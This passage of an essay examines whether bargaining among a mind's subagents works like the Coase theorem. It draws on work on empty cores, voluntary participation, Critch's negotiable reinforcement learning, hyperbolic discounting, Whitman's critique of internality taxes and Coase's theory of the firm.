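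*When Do Market Games Have Transferable Utility?* (Bergstrom and Varian, 1985) shows that, under some technical conditions, markets have transferable utility if and only if people's indirect utility can take the Gorman polar form. Indirect utility is the most utility a person can get from an income m at prices p. In the Gorman form it equals aᵢ(p) + b(p)m. The first term can differ from person to person, but b(p), the utility of an extra dollar, is the same for everyone at every income. Moving a dollar from one person to another therefore lowers one person's utility by as much as it raises the other's.

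Hours are unlikely to meet this condition, because a subagent that favours sleep values the first hour of the night far more than the ninth.

Invariance can fail even when the parties have money. Medema and Zerbe imagine an economy that produces only beef and fish, in which fertiliser from the pastures harms the fish. Each group of producers prefers to eat what it produces. If the law stops holding the beef producers liable, they become richer and buy more beef, so the economy produces more of it. A subagent that gained control might likewise use its new wealth to further its own aim.

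Medema and Zerbe also report surveys on environmental goods in which people wanted two to nineteen times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. If subagents are like this, whichever one holds an entitlement will tend to keep it. Medema and Zerbe conclude that such effects refute the invariance claim but not the efficiency claim.

A common scale of value in the brain does not give subagents a way to pay each other. Neuroscientists have found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, tends to rise with how much a person values quite different rewards, such as snacks and money. This suggests that a brain can compare reading and exercise on one scale, and one reply is that this scale is already a common currency. But it is only a way to compare options, much as a judge can rank two people's needs even if neither can pay the other.

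If the brain picks whatever scores highest, it may not matter which drive holds the entitlement, but then the drives are not bargaining. The imaging evidence also does not show where the scores come from. A region that tracks a person's choices would appear to use a common scale even if one drive had set the weights in its own favour. There would be better evidence for invariance if changing which drive has control by default did not change what the person chooses.

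### Three parties and no stable deal

Two parties who reach an efficient deal cannot both do better by abandoning it, but when there are three parties, two of them may do better by dropping the third. *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009) restates an example that the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen gave in 1981. Two factories, A and B, emit smoke that raises the costs of a laundry, C. The factories have the right to pollute, and bargaining is free. Without a deal, A earns $3,000, B earns $8,000 and C earns $24,000.

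| Who makes a deal | Joint profit | Their profits without a deal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $15,000 | $11,000 | $4,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 | $27,000 | $4,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 | $32,000 | $4,000 |
| All three | $40,000 | $35,000 | $5,000 |

The efficient arrangement is for the laundry to pay both factories to close, which gives the three firms a gain of $5,000 to share. However they divide it, the two firms with the smallest shares together get at most two thirds, or about $3,333, but they could gain $4,000 by making a deal without the third. So for every possible division, there is a pair of firms that can overturn it. In economics, the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on, and in this example it is empty.

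Guzzini and Palestrini reach the same result by adding up what each pair can earn. To keep every pair satisfied, A and B must get at least $15,000 between them, A and C at least $31,000, and B and C at least $36,000. These amounts total $82,000 and count each firm twice, so the three firms would need $41,000, but they have only $40,000.

Suppose they begin with $4,750 for A, $9,750 for B and $25,500 for C. B and C have $35,250 between them and could have $36,000 without A, so they drop A and take $10,000 and $26,000. A is back to $3,000. A and B now have $13,000 between them and could have $15,000 together, so B leaves C for A. If A takes all of the gain, it has $5,000, and C is back to $24,000. A and C now have $29,000 between them and could have $31,000 together, so A leaves B for C. Aivazian and Callen thought this would go on forever. *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem* (Vind, 1992)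 quotes their conclusion that the Coase theorem cannot be proved when the core is empty.

The instability disappears if the factories are liable for the smoke. The laundry would earn $40,000 if the factories closed and $24,000 if they kept running, so they would have to pay it at least $16,000 to stay open. Together they can earn only $15,000, so they close. The initial entitlement therefore determines whether a stable deal exists.

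A person might have three subagents, for work, family and sport, any two of which can take over the weekly schedule. If the subagents' payoffs were like the three firms' profits, the person would keep changing plans even without new information. No utility function over weekly schedules would fit this behaviour, just as none fitted the circular swaps of drinks.

This can't happen in Wentworth's pizza committee, because each member has a veto. If all three firms had to sign every agreement, no pair could break away, and any division of the $40,000 that left each firm better off than without a deal would be stable. So the core can be empty only in agents where some parts can act without the consent of the rest.

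Coase, in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He calculated what would happen if pairs of firms took turns making deals and always split the gain equally. Over time, A would average about $4,333, B $9,333 and C $25,333. All three would know that they would do better with the division that began the cycle.

Coase therefore expected the factories and the laundry to write penalties into their contract. Each factory might owe the laundry $10,000 per period if it reopened, and the laundry might owe $20,000 per period to any factory it left out of a new deal. B and C would then not drop A for an extra $750. Medema and Zerbe consider Aivazian and Callen's objection refuted.

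That seems too strong. Penalties can keep firms from breaking a contract they have signed, but before signing they could still cycle through the same proposals. Guzzini and Palestrini show that reputation can also stop the cycle, if each broken agreement makes a firm's later deals costly enough. Subagents deal with each other every day, so something similar might work for them if the agent remembers which of them broke agreements. But Guzzini and Palestrini concede that reputation does not guarantee that the parties reach the efficient deal.

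Transaction costs can even make a deal stable. Suppose it costs $2,000 to draw up any agreement, however many firms sign it. Each pair's gain falls from $4,000 to $2,000, and the gain from the three-way deal falls from $5,000 to $3,000. If the firms split that equally, any two of them get $2,000 between them, as much as they could gain without the third, so the deal is now stable.

The effect of transaction costs depends on how they grow. Guzzini and Palestrini show that a fixed cost per agreement makes an empty core less likely, while a fixed cost per participant makes no difference. Aivazian and Callen showed in 2003 that costs that rise steeply with the number of participants make the problem worse. Cheaper communication between subagents could therefore make an agent less stable, if it mainly helps pairs make deals against the third.

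### Gaining by staying away

Penalty clauses work only on parties that sign. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that if agreements are truly voluntary, each party must first decide whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain. In a simple model of a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it, they found outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient. Very small transaction costs were enough to upset the efficient outcome.

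*Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (Okada, 2022) gives a numerical example with three parties that also works for subagents. Suppose each subagent has an hour that it can keep or give up for exercise. An hour it keeps is worth 1 to that subagent alone. An hour of exercise is worth 0.6 to each of the three, because they share a body. No subagent would give up its hour on its own, since it would lose 1 to gain 0.6.

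| Who takes part | Each participant gets | Each outsider gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.8 | – | 5.4 |
| Two | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| One or none | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If one subagent stays out, the other two still gain by exercising for two hours. The outsider shares the benefit and keeps its own hour, so it gets 2.2 instead of 1.8. Neither of the other two will leave, because the deal would then collapse and everyone would get 1. So if the subagents decide only once whether to take part, two exercise, the third free-rides, and together they get 0.8 less than if all three took part.

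Excluding those who don't pay may not solve this, as Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) show in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*. A party can stay away while others provide the good, then negotiate for access. For example, suppose a good costs 12 to build and is worth 10 to each of two parties. If they share the cost equally, each gains 4. If one waits, the other may build it alone and sell access for 5. The one that waited gains 5, and the builder gains only 3. Each would therefore rather wait for the other to build, and if both wait, neither gets anything.

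Okada replies that the parties can renegotiate. Suppose two subagents have agreed to exercise without the third. All three could still gain by bringing the third in and splitting the extra 0.8, which would give the third about 2.47 and the others about 1.47 each. But if the first two expect this, they do better to refuse any deal without the third and start again on equal terms, which gives each subagent 1.8. The third then gains nothing by staying out, so it may as well join at once.

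Okada proved that if negotiations are unlikely enough to break down between rounds, there is an equilibrium in which everybody joins in the first round. The proof relies on binding contracts and side payments, so it may not apply to subagents that have nothing to pay with. Okada also sets aside an equilibrium in which nobody ever takes part because nobody expects anybody else to. In experiments, Hong and Lim (2016) found that voluntary participation reduced efficiency less than Dixit and Olson had predicted, though the outcome was still not fully efficient.

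Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that incentives can make bargaining among many firms fail even if negotiation costs nothing. In their model, a firm that replaces a worker with AI saves on wages, but the worker then spends less, which lowers the revenue of every firm in the sector.

Suppose there are seven firms, automating a task saves 70 cents, and the resulting loss of spending is 35 cents. The firm that automates bears only a seventh of that loss, or 5 cents. In the model, each further task is harder to automate, so the firms stop short of full automation. If the parameter for this difficulty is $1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although they would all earn more if each automated 35%.

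If six of the seven firms agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would automate 40% of their tasks, while the seventh would stay at 65%. Each of the six would earn about 5 cents more per task than with no automation, and the seventh would earn about 9 cents more. If the seventh joined the agreement, its gain would be only 6 cents, so each firm would prefer to stay out while the others limit their automation.

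Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the obstacle is incentive compatibility, not transaction costs, because each firm profits from automating too much, whatever the others do. But they assume that agreements are not binding and that firms cannot observe how much their rivals automate. In Dahlman's terms, these are problems of enforcement and information, which the Coase theorem assumes away. Within their model, a binding agreement among all seven firms would be efficient. Their argument therefore does not refute the theorem, though it shows why a firm might refuse to sign such an agreement.

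How serious this is for a composite agent depends on whether its parts can refuse to take part. An engineer can design a machine whose components must all take part and can observe one another. Dixit and Olson likewise describe a kind of coercion that restores efficiency. People have less control over their own parts. Someone may reach a sensible compromise between health and career while the part that craves cigarettes gives up nothing and still benefits from a healthier body.

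### When the parts disagree about the facts

Efficient subagents maximise a single weighted sum of their utilities if they share beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what happens when their beliefs differ. In the paper, two players with different aims and beliefs agree on a policy for a machine that will act for both over time. Each knows the other's beliefs but keeps its own.

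Critch proved that an efficient policy uses each player's own beliefs to evaluate how well an action serves that player. After each observation the machine makes, the policy also multiplies each player's weight by the probability that player had assigned to the observation.

Suppose a person has two subagents, one that favours writing novels and one that favours a steady job. They start with equal weights while a publisher considers the person's first novel. The writing subagent thinks the chance of acceptance is 0.9, and the other thinks it is 0.3.

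| What the publisher does | Writing subagent's weight | Job subagent's weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 3 to 1 |
| Rejects | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 1 to 7 |

The arithmetic for revising how much each subagent's aims count is the same as in Bayes' rule for revising beliefs. Both subagents accept this in advance as a bet in which each gains influence in the case it considers more likely and gives up influence in the case it considers less likely.

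Critch illustrates the gain with a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If they agree that Alice gets all of a red cake and Bob gets all of a green one, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

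No robot with fixed weights can carry out this agreement. With equal weights, it always splits the cake, because the weighted sum is 20 if they share and 15 if one of them gets everything. If Alice's weight is more than two thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour. Under Critch's rule, equal weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob if the cake is red. Giving Alice everything then scores higher than sharing, 27 to 20.

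The agreement maximises a fixed weighting of Alice's and Bob's initial expectations, which are both 27. But those expectations use different probabilities, so their weighted sum isn't the expected value of one fixed combination of the two utility functions.

Five events like the publisher's acceptance would shift equal weights to 243 to 1. The job subagent would then have almost no influence, even though only its forecasts were at fault. An observer might think that the person's values had changed in response to facts. Critch suggests that the process might feel to the person like finding the answer to a moral question.

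One can still describe such an agent as coherent. Critch proved that an efficient policy is also the best policy for a single agent that is unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one world, Alice's beliefs are correct and her utility function is the right one to maximise, and in the other the same is true of Bob's. This agent has one utility function, which depends on a hidden fact that Critch calls a fiction. The would-be novelist would have to treat the publisher's acceptance as evidence that writing is more worthwhile than a steady job, though neither subagent regards it as such.

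A better reply is that parts of one agent usually share their evidence. If they come to agree on the probabilities, their weights stop changing, and the policy maximises a fixed weighted sum again. Critch says it is critical to assume that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but notes that this is unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has seen things she has not. She would then want to learn from him, and might give up some weight in exchange for his information.

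Sharing evidence would also protect the parts from bets they may regret. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from their agreement, but one will get 30 from the cake and the other nothing. If red and green are equally likely, each gets 15 on average, less than the 20 each would get by splitting the cake.

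## The view that internal bargains are real but costly

Critch's machine carries out whatever Alice and Bob agreed, even if one of them comes to regret it. People have no such machine, so someone who decides on Sunday to go to bed early all week has to decide again on Monday night, when there is a film on. According to one tradition in psychology and economics, people manage this by making deals between their present and future selves, and these deals often fail because they are hard to enforce. The selves are the subagents, and some writers assign one to each moment, while others assign one to each lasting interest, such as health or pleasure.

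### Bargaining with tomorrow

The psychiatrist George Ainslie traces the problem to how people discount delayed rewards. In standard economics, a reward loses the same proportion of its remaining value with each day of delay, so a person's ranking of two future rewards doesn't change as they get closer. *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (Ainslie, 2003) reviews experiments in which the choices of people and animals fitted a hyperbolic curve better. On this curve, the present value of a reward is A / (1 + kD), where A is its size, D is the delay and k measures impatience.

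Suppose a late film is worth 6 to a woman on the night she watches it, an early night is worth 10 to her the next day, and k is 1 per day. Nine days ahead, she prefers the early night, because its discounted value is 10/11, or about 0.91, and the film's is 6/10, or 0.6. On the night itself, the film is worth 6 and the early night is worth 10/2, or 5, so she stays up.

Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, describes such reversals between rewards that are all years away, though some economists blame them on the sudden appeal of whatever is available at once. Some people would rather have $50 in a year than $100 in three years. When both payments are delayed by three more years, these people often no longer prefer the $50.

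Hyperbolic discounting also suggests a remedy. If the woman could choose for four nights together, she would choose sleep.

| Night | Value of film, as seen tonight | Value of sleep, as seen tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 6 | 5 |
| Tomorrow | 3 | 3.33 |
| In two days | 2 | 2.5 |
| In three days | 1.5 | 2 |
| Total | 12.5 | 12.83 |

This would not work with standard discounting. If each day of delay halved the value of a reward, the film would be worth more every night, by 6 to 5 tonight, 3 to 2.5 tomorrow, and so on, however many nights she added.

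Kirby and Guastello offered students a smaller sum of money immediately or a larger sum a week later. Students who chose for five weeks at once took the larger sum substantially more often than those who chose each week. Rats also waited more often when one choice settled three trials. In both experiments, though, the researchers made the choices binding, so no later self could back out. The students gave better evidence of internal bargaining when they chose week by week but were told that each choice might indicate what they would choose later. They showed intermediate self-control even though nothing bound their later choices.

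Ainslie compares a person's successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any single round but all do better if everyone cooperates. Tonight's self wants to watch the film and have every later self go to bed early. Tomorrow's self can't punish tonight's, which will no longer exist. But if the woman stays up tonight, she will be less confident that she can keep to her plan, so she will have less to lose by staying up again tomorrow. This harms tonight's self much as retaliation would. A personal rule such as "no films on weeknights" strengthens the effect by making every weeknight a test of the whole plan.

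At a conference, Ainslie asked the audience to imagine a game show in which people take turns saying "cooperate" or "defect". A player who defects gets one euro. When a player cooperates, everyone in the room, including that player, gets ten cents. Cooperating costs the player 90 cents, so it pays only if it leads at least ten later players to cooperate who would otherwise have defected. If twenty players all cooperate, each gets two euros, and if they all defect, each gets one. No player moves twice, so nobody can retaliate, but each choice affects what later players expect.

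When Ainslie and two colleagues tried this game for real money with recovering addicts, social pressure influenced the players more than the payoffs did. In a two-person version, the researchers gave players false reports of their partner's moves. Defections did more damage than later cooperation repaired, and their effects lasted longer than those of cooperation. Lapses of will seem to follow the same pattern.

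Ainslie and John Monterosso also describe a smoker who is trying to quit. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now, she has no reason to refuse a cigarette today. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, one more cigarette seems harmless. Refusing is worthwhile only if today's choice affects tomorrow's. The example shows how a precedent could give someone a reason to abstain, but not how often real smokers abstain for that reason.

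Ainslie concedes that this account doesn't yield a single prediction from a person's incentives. With the same films and the same need for sleep, the woman may keep or break her rule depending on which she expects to do. Researchers testing the theory therefore have to measure or change expectations separately from incentives, as Kirby and Guastello did with their hint.

### Whitman's application of Coase

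Economists call the costs people impose on their future selves internalities, by analogy with externalities, such as the costs a factory imposes on its neighbours. In 2001, Jonathan Gruber and Botond Koszegi calculated that the internalities of smoking justified a tax of about a dollar or more per pack. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed similar taxes on unhealthy food.

Whitman (2006) replied in *Against the New Paternalism* that these economists had borrowed Pigou's theory of pollution and ignored Coase's answer to it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published the paper and promoted it as a rebuttal of the case for cigarette and fat taxes. That origin is a reason to check whether the paper's model supports its policy conclusion, but the model can be judged separately.

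Whitman first argues that internalities are reciprocal. A present self that overeats harms the future self, but a future-oriented self that throws away the ice cream harms the present one. Many people would choose $110 in 101 days over $100 in 100 days, yet take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. They would be consistent if they waited in both cases or took the earlier payment in both, and the inconsistency alone doesn't show which would be better. The future self may also be able to avoid the harm more easily, for example by exercising more.

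Whitman then describes three kinds of internal bargain. The first is collusion between successive selves, as in Ainslie's theory. Each self gives up some pleasure because the others will do the same.

The second is a division of control between a self that favours immediate pleasure and one that favours long-term interests. If both try to control everything, the first binges whenever it can and the second spoils the fun with guilt. Both may prefer a rule such as "I smoke only at parties", or a fixed gambling fund that the person can lose without guilt. Exceptions are what the pleasure-seeking self gets in return here, whereas in a collusive deal they are a threat. But dividing a budget may satisfy neither side. In the model in *Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025), a central "ego" splits the money, each self spends its share on its favourite good, and neither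 gets its preferred mix.

The third kind is exchange. If the future-oriented self controls the money and the present-oriented self controls what the person eats, the future-oriented self can offer a new CD in return for skipping the fried chicken. As with the swap between the commute and the free hour, this works because each side controls something the other values.

Whitman cites research showing that people reward themselves for effort, keep separate mental budgets, and sometimes choose a luxury over cash as a lottery prize to make sure they enjoy it. These habits fit the theory, but they don't prove that two parties made a deal, because a single planner who knew that treats improve motivation might do the same.

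### A snack and a tax

In Whitman's main example, eating a Twinkie, a packaged cake, is worth $5 to the present self and will cost the future self $4 in worse health, for a net gain of $1. If the selves can bargain freely, the future self will offer at most $4 to prevent it, and the present self will want at least $5, so the person eats the Twinkie.

If the state imposes a $1.50 tax on the snack and the present self pays it, the snack is worth only $3.50 to the present self. The future self can then pay the present self between $3.50 and $4 to skip it, so the person misses a snack that was worth eating.

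The present self might instead pay the tax on credit. It still gains $5 from eating, but the future self now faces $4 in harm and $1.50 in debt, so it will offer up to $5.50 to prevent this. The selves again agree to skip the snack, but the future self pays at least $5 for the agreement, although without the tax it would have lost only $4.

If bargaining is impossible, the present self ignores the harm and eats anything it enjoys, so a tax can help. If the present self pays the tax, one can compare the two cases by how much a snack that does $4 of harm must be worth before the person eats it.

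| | No tax | $1.50 tax | $4 tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free internal bargaining | More than $4 | More than $5.50 | More than $8 |
| No internal bargaining | More than $0 | More than $1.50 | More than $4 |

The efficient threshold is $4. People who bargain freely reach it without a tax, but those who can't bargain at all need a $4 tax. The tax fails if they borrow to pay it, because the present self eats as before and the future self has to repay the debt.

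Whitman accepts that real people fall between these extremes. He argues that regulators can't tell how much bargaining already goes on, and that one tax can't suit everyone. O'Donoghue and Rabin answer that such a tax may do very little harm to people with good self-control while helping the others a great deal.

Whitman's numbers give some support to this answer. Among people who bargain freely, the $1.50 tax stops only snacks worth between $4 and $5.50, a loss of at most $1.50 each. Among people who can't bargain, it stops snacks worth less than $1.50 that do $4 of harm, a gain of at least $2.50 each. If snacks of every value are equally common, the average loss is $0.75 and the average gain is $3.25. The tax then does more good than harm if more than about 19% of people can't bargain, assuming that the others bargain freely, that nobody pays by borrowing, and that the state returns the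 revenue. Whitman's example shows that a tax doesn't have to help, but it doesn't show that a small tax is a mistake.

### What makes a deal hold

Whitman thinks enforcement is the most serious of the transaction costs Coase listed when the bargain is between selves within one person. Bluffing should be less of a problem than it is between strangers, because the selves share a mind. But no court will enforce their agreements, so the agreements have to be self-enforcing.

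A deal enforces itself if the present self gains no more by breaking it than it would lose when cooperation ended. Let g be the immediate gain from breaking the deal, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the present value of cooperating rather than defecting on each later day. If a breach would certainly end all cooperation, the condition is

g ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

For the woman with the film, g is 1, the difference between 6 and 5. The advantage of sleep is 0.33 tomorrow and 0.5 on each of the two days after that. These add up to 1.33, so the deal holds if at least three later nights depend on it. If she looks six nights ahead, the total is 2.62.

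Keeping track of the rule may take effort. If that effort reduces her payoff by 0.5 on each of the seven nights, the total reduction has a present value of about 1.30. The deal still holds, because this is less than the 1.62 she gains overall from giving up the film (2.62 − 1). If the reduction is 0.7 a night, the total is about 1.82 and the deal fails. Whitman cites a study in which John Ameriks, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy identified monitoring ability as one of the skills that help households restrain their spending.

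The deal also depends on her noticing a breach and treating it as one. Suppose there is a two-in-three chance she will forget about tonight's film or decide it was a special case. The expected loss from watching it is then a third of 2.62, or 0.87. This is less than 1, so she watches it. In Ainslie's terms, she has an incentive to rationalise.

An approaching end can also undo the deal. With only two nights left after tonight, the future advantage is 0.83, so she watches the film even if she trusts her later selves. If she foresees this, cooperating on the previous night can't protect anything later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier night, so the whole deal collapses. Cowen (1991), in *Self-Constraint Versus Self-Liberation*, suggests that a diet may never begin if the dieter knows it will end with a binge. Open-ended rules avoid this collapse, as does uncertainty about the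 last day.

Self-imposed penalties have a similar weakness. Someone may resolve to skip dinner if they miss a run, but once they have missed it, skipping dinner won't undo that. They can also take a reward they haven't earned. A penalty therefore needs its own self-enforcing rule, unless someone else can impose it.

### Outside help and rigid rules

If the woman bets a friend 2 units that she will go to bed early, staying up loses her 1 instead of gaining her 1. The bet works even on the last night. People also join groups such as Alcoholics Anonymous, set up automatic savings, or accept deadlines. Victor Hugo is said to have had his valet hide his clothes so he would stay in and write.

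This help can be expensive. Ainslie cites Klaus Wertenbroch's finding that shoppers buy tempting foods in small packages even when larger ones are much cheaper per unit. Part of the price difference is a cost of enforcement. Researchers can measure it without knowing whether the shopper's diet succeeds, so it is useful for testing explanations that appeal to transaction costs.

The law gives little help in enforcing internal bargains. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that nobody can make a legally binding promise to themselves, because the person who receives a promise can always waive it. Schelling (1982) notes in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* that an American weight-loss clinic can't hold a client who asks to leave, even if the client begged on arrival to be held. But the army can hold a recruit, because it has its own interest in the contract.

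Without outside help, people tend to rely on simple, inflexible rules. "Never smoke" is easier to enforce than "smoke only when it is worth it", which leaves room for an excuse every time. A clear exception, such as a holiday, does less damage because it sets no precedent for ordinary days. But a simple rule sometimes forbids things that every self would allow. For example, a person may refuse cake at a friend's wedding because they are afraid that one slice would lead to more.

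### Paying an earlier self

A deal can also fail because the later self cannot pay. Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, models a person as three successive selves with equal incomes. Smoking gives the middle self a pleasure worth 1 and does the last self harm worth α, which is more than 1. The person can save at an interest rate r but cannot borrow.

The last self would pay up to α to prevent the smoking. One dollar in the last period is worth 1/(1 + r) dollars in the middle one, so the payment is large enough if α is greater than 1 + r. If the interest rate is 5% and the harm is 1.20, the last self could offer the equivalent of about 1.14, and the middle self would accept anything above 1. But money can move from a later self to an earlier one only through borrowing, and nobody will lend to this person, so the middle self smokes. Rasmusen calls this a missing market. Banning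 smoking and transferring money to the middle self would make both better off, even if the person discounts the future in the standard way.

Unlimited borrowing doesn't solve the problem. In the model, the impatient first self borrows against all future income and spends the money, leaving the last self too poor to bargain. If the last self held the right to decide about smoking, the person would not smoke, because the middle self would have no money to buy that right. The outcome therefore depends on who holds the right, so the invariance claim fails. The deal would work only if a lender advanced money on the condition that the person not smoke.

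Patience also makes bargaining difficult. If the middle self already saves for the last one, it values an extra dollar of savings at least as much as an extra dollar of spending. Offering it money from the last self then won't induce it to agree, because it could already have spent that money.

### Bargaining in the shadow of a fight

Selves that fail to agree may compete for control. *Multiself Bargaining* (Henkel, 2021) models two selves that enjoy the same things at any moment but differ in patience. Without an agreement, they enter a Tullock contest to decide what the person does. Each self spends effort, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

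As a simplified example, suppose that control of an evening is worth 8 to each self. Each does best to put effort worth 2 into the contest, perhaps by causing guilt or distraction. Each then has an even chance of winning, so its expected gain is 4 minus the 2 it put in, or 2. If they tossed a coin instead, each could expect 4. If control is worth 8 to one self and only 4 to the other, the first puts in twice as much effort and wins two thirds of the time.

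In Henkel's model, the selves foresee the contest and negotiate to avoid it. They choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what they would expect from fighting, which is the Nash bargaining solution. A self that would do well in a fight therefore gets better terms even if no fight takes place. The person's preferences can reverse as rewards get closer, but the change is smooth, whereas the most common economic model of impatience has a single jump.

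The person may also violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Someone who chooses tea over coffee might choose coffee once juice is also available. An unchosen option can affect the deal if one self would have picked it after winning the contest.

Each deal may be efficient while the person's choices as a whole fit no single utility function, because the weight each self receives depends on the fight it could have started over that particular set of options. To become coherent, the selves would have to settle their weights once, before they knew which choices they would face, and then stick to them, which again requires a way to enforce the agreement.

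### Should the self that makes the rules win?

Gruber and Koszegi judge a policy by how well it serves the earliest self, which plans the person's life before temptation arrives. This standard is appealing for smoking, where a decision made a year in advance is probably wiser than one made with a cigarette in hand. It is less appealing in an example from Rasmusen. A man might commit himself to climbing Mount Everest without oxygen next year so that he can boast about it at a party tonight, even though his later self would get frostbite.

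Cowen argues that the rule-making self should not automatically take priority. He grants that alcohol and hard drugs often call for firm control, but thinks too much discipline can also harm a person. His extreme example is Immanuel Kant, who had a servant wake him at five every morning and refuse his pleas to sleep longer. On his walks, Kant avoided perspiring or breathing through his mouth. According to the biographer Cowen cites, this anxious regularity eventually came to control him.

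The impulsive self also sometimes plans ahead. During the Second World War, some Americans who heard radio appeals for war bonds telephoned at once to commit themselves before they had second thoughts. An employee who wants to keep drinking at weekends may volunteer to be on call, which makes an alcohol-free camping trip harder to arrange. If both sides can plan ahead and bind the person, foresight does not reliably indicate which one to support.

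Some impulses, however, are mistakes. Rasmusen quotes Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel on American visitors to London, who step into the road after looking the wrong way. Pulling them back doesn't favour one self over another, because no part of them wanted to be hit by a lorry. A tax on snacks does favour one self over another if overeating is more like a real disagreement about how to live than like this kind of mistake. Efficiency can't settle such a disagreement, since an outcome that favours either self may be efficient.

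### Selves that never meet

A contract normally requires both parties to agree. A woman's 70-year-old self can't agree to anything her 30-year-old self proposes, and by 70 she can't withdraw concessions her younger self has already enjoyed. Schelling thought it hard, though perhaps not impossible, for selves to negotiate if they are never present together, and he saw no internal mediator who could do it for them. He suggested that each self might appoint a lawyer empowered to reach and enforce a deal for it, but noted that this arrangement has no legal standing.

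Ainslie's bargains can work without the selves meeting, because each self only has to expect that later selves will treat its choice as a precedent. That makes the bargains closer to a custom than to a contract, and they aren't binding in the way the Coase theorem assumes agreements are. Whitman's division of control is easier to describe as a contract, because a person's interests in health and in pleasure can exist at the same time, even if only one guides any given choice.

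A more basic objection is that the parts of a mind may be unable to bargain at all. *Akrasia as a collective action problem*, an online essay about acting against one's better judgement, imagines a woman, Maud, who keeps hitting the snooze button. Her morning self bears the whole burden of getting up, while the selves who live through the rest of the day get the benefits. The essay suggests she could negotiate by promising herself a good breakfast. Commenters replied that groups of neurons may compete but are nothing like small people who can negotiate, and one recommended an alarm clock that rolls away.

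One self can influence another without elaborate negotiation. In Ainslie's experiments, pigeons sometimes pecked a key whose only effect was to remove a later temptation, so that they would wait for more food. The earlier pigeon offered the later one nothing in exchange for the lost option, so this is control rather than a bargain. Maud's rolling alarm clock works the same way.

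## The view that a central authority replaces bargaining

Maud's rolling alarm clock gets her out of bed without any agreement between her selves. Similarly, a manager in a company usually gives an order instead of negotiating a price. An agent with conflicting parts might likewise act as a single agent because a central part controls the others. If control takes less effort than bargaining, one would expect to find it wherever internal deals have high transaction costs.

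### Why firms exist

Economists in the 1930s taught that prices coordinate production. If carpenters earn more making doors than windows, some will switch to doors until the difference disappears. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that a worker inside a company moves from one department to another because a manager says so, not because prices have changed. Coase asked why companies exist at all if markets can coordinate production without them.

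Coase answered that using a market has transaction costs, which he then called "marketing costs", as Essential Scholars' *Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) notes. An employment contract reduces them by replacing many separate contracts with one. The worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow the employer's directions within limits. Such a contract is most useful when the employer can't say in advance which tasks will need doing.

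Coase then had to explain why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. He argued that each extra task tends to cost more to organise than the last, and that managers of larger firms make more mistakes about where to use people and equipment. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction itself costs as much as using the market or leaving the transaction to another firm. Suppose every outside purchase costs a bakery $10 in searching and haggling. Managing one task in-house costs $4, and each further task costs $2 more than the one before. The bakery does three tasks itself, at $4, $6 and $8, breaks even on a fourth, and buys the rest.

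Cheaper communication can move this boundary in either direction. A telephone helps a manager run a distant branch, but it also helps the manager deal with a distant supplier. Firms grow only if cheaper communication lowers the cost of managing branches more than the cost of dealing with suppliers.

Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for work on this question, argued that authority should work better than contracts when the parties make investments that are worth little outside their relationship, when the future is uncertain, and when they deal with each other often. For example, a supplier might spend $100,000 on a machine that makes parts for one car manufacturer and that it could resell for $10,000. Once the supplier has the machine, the manufacturer can demand lower prices, and the supplier will give in as long as it still earns more than it would by selling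 the machine.

A long contract could protect the supplier, but if car designs keep changing, the contract will soon be out of date and the two companies can haggle again over every revision. If the manufacturer owns the supplier, it can tell it to make the new part. Buying and running a supplier is expensive, so this makes sense only if the two deal with each other often.

Williamson assumes bounded rationality, meaning that people can't foresee and write down everything that might happen, and opportunism, meaning that some people will mislead or exploit others if they benefit from it. He needs both assumptions because people with perfect foresight could rely on one complete contract, and people who were never opportunistic could rely on a promise to deal fairly with surprises.

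Authority has its own problems. Head office knows less about a department than the people in it, who may exaggerate their needs to get a bigger budget. Incentives also weaken, because a salaried department head, unlike an independent supplier, mostly doesn't keep what they save by cutting waste. Williamson asked why a large firm couldn't treat its departments like independent suppliers and intervene only when that would help. He answered that head office can't credibly promise such restraint, so a department head who saves money has reason to fear that head office will take the savings.

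### Authority inside a mind

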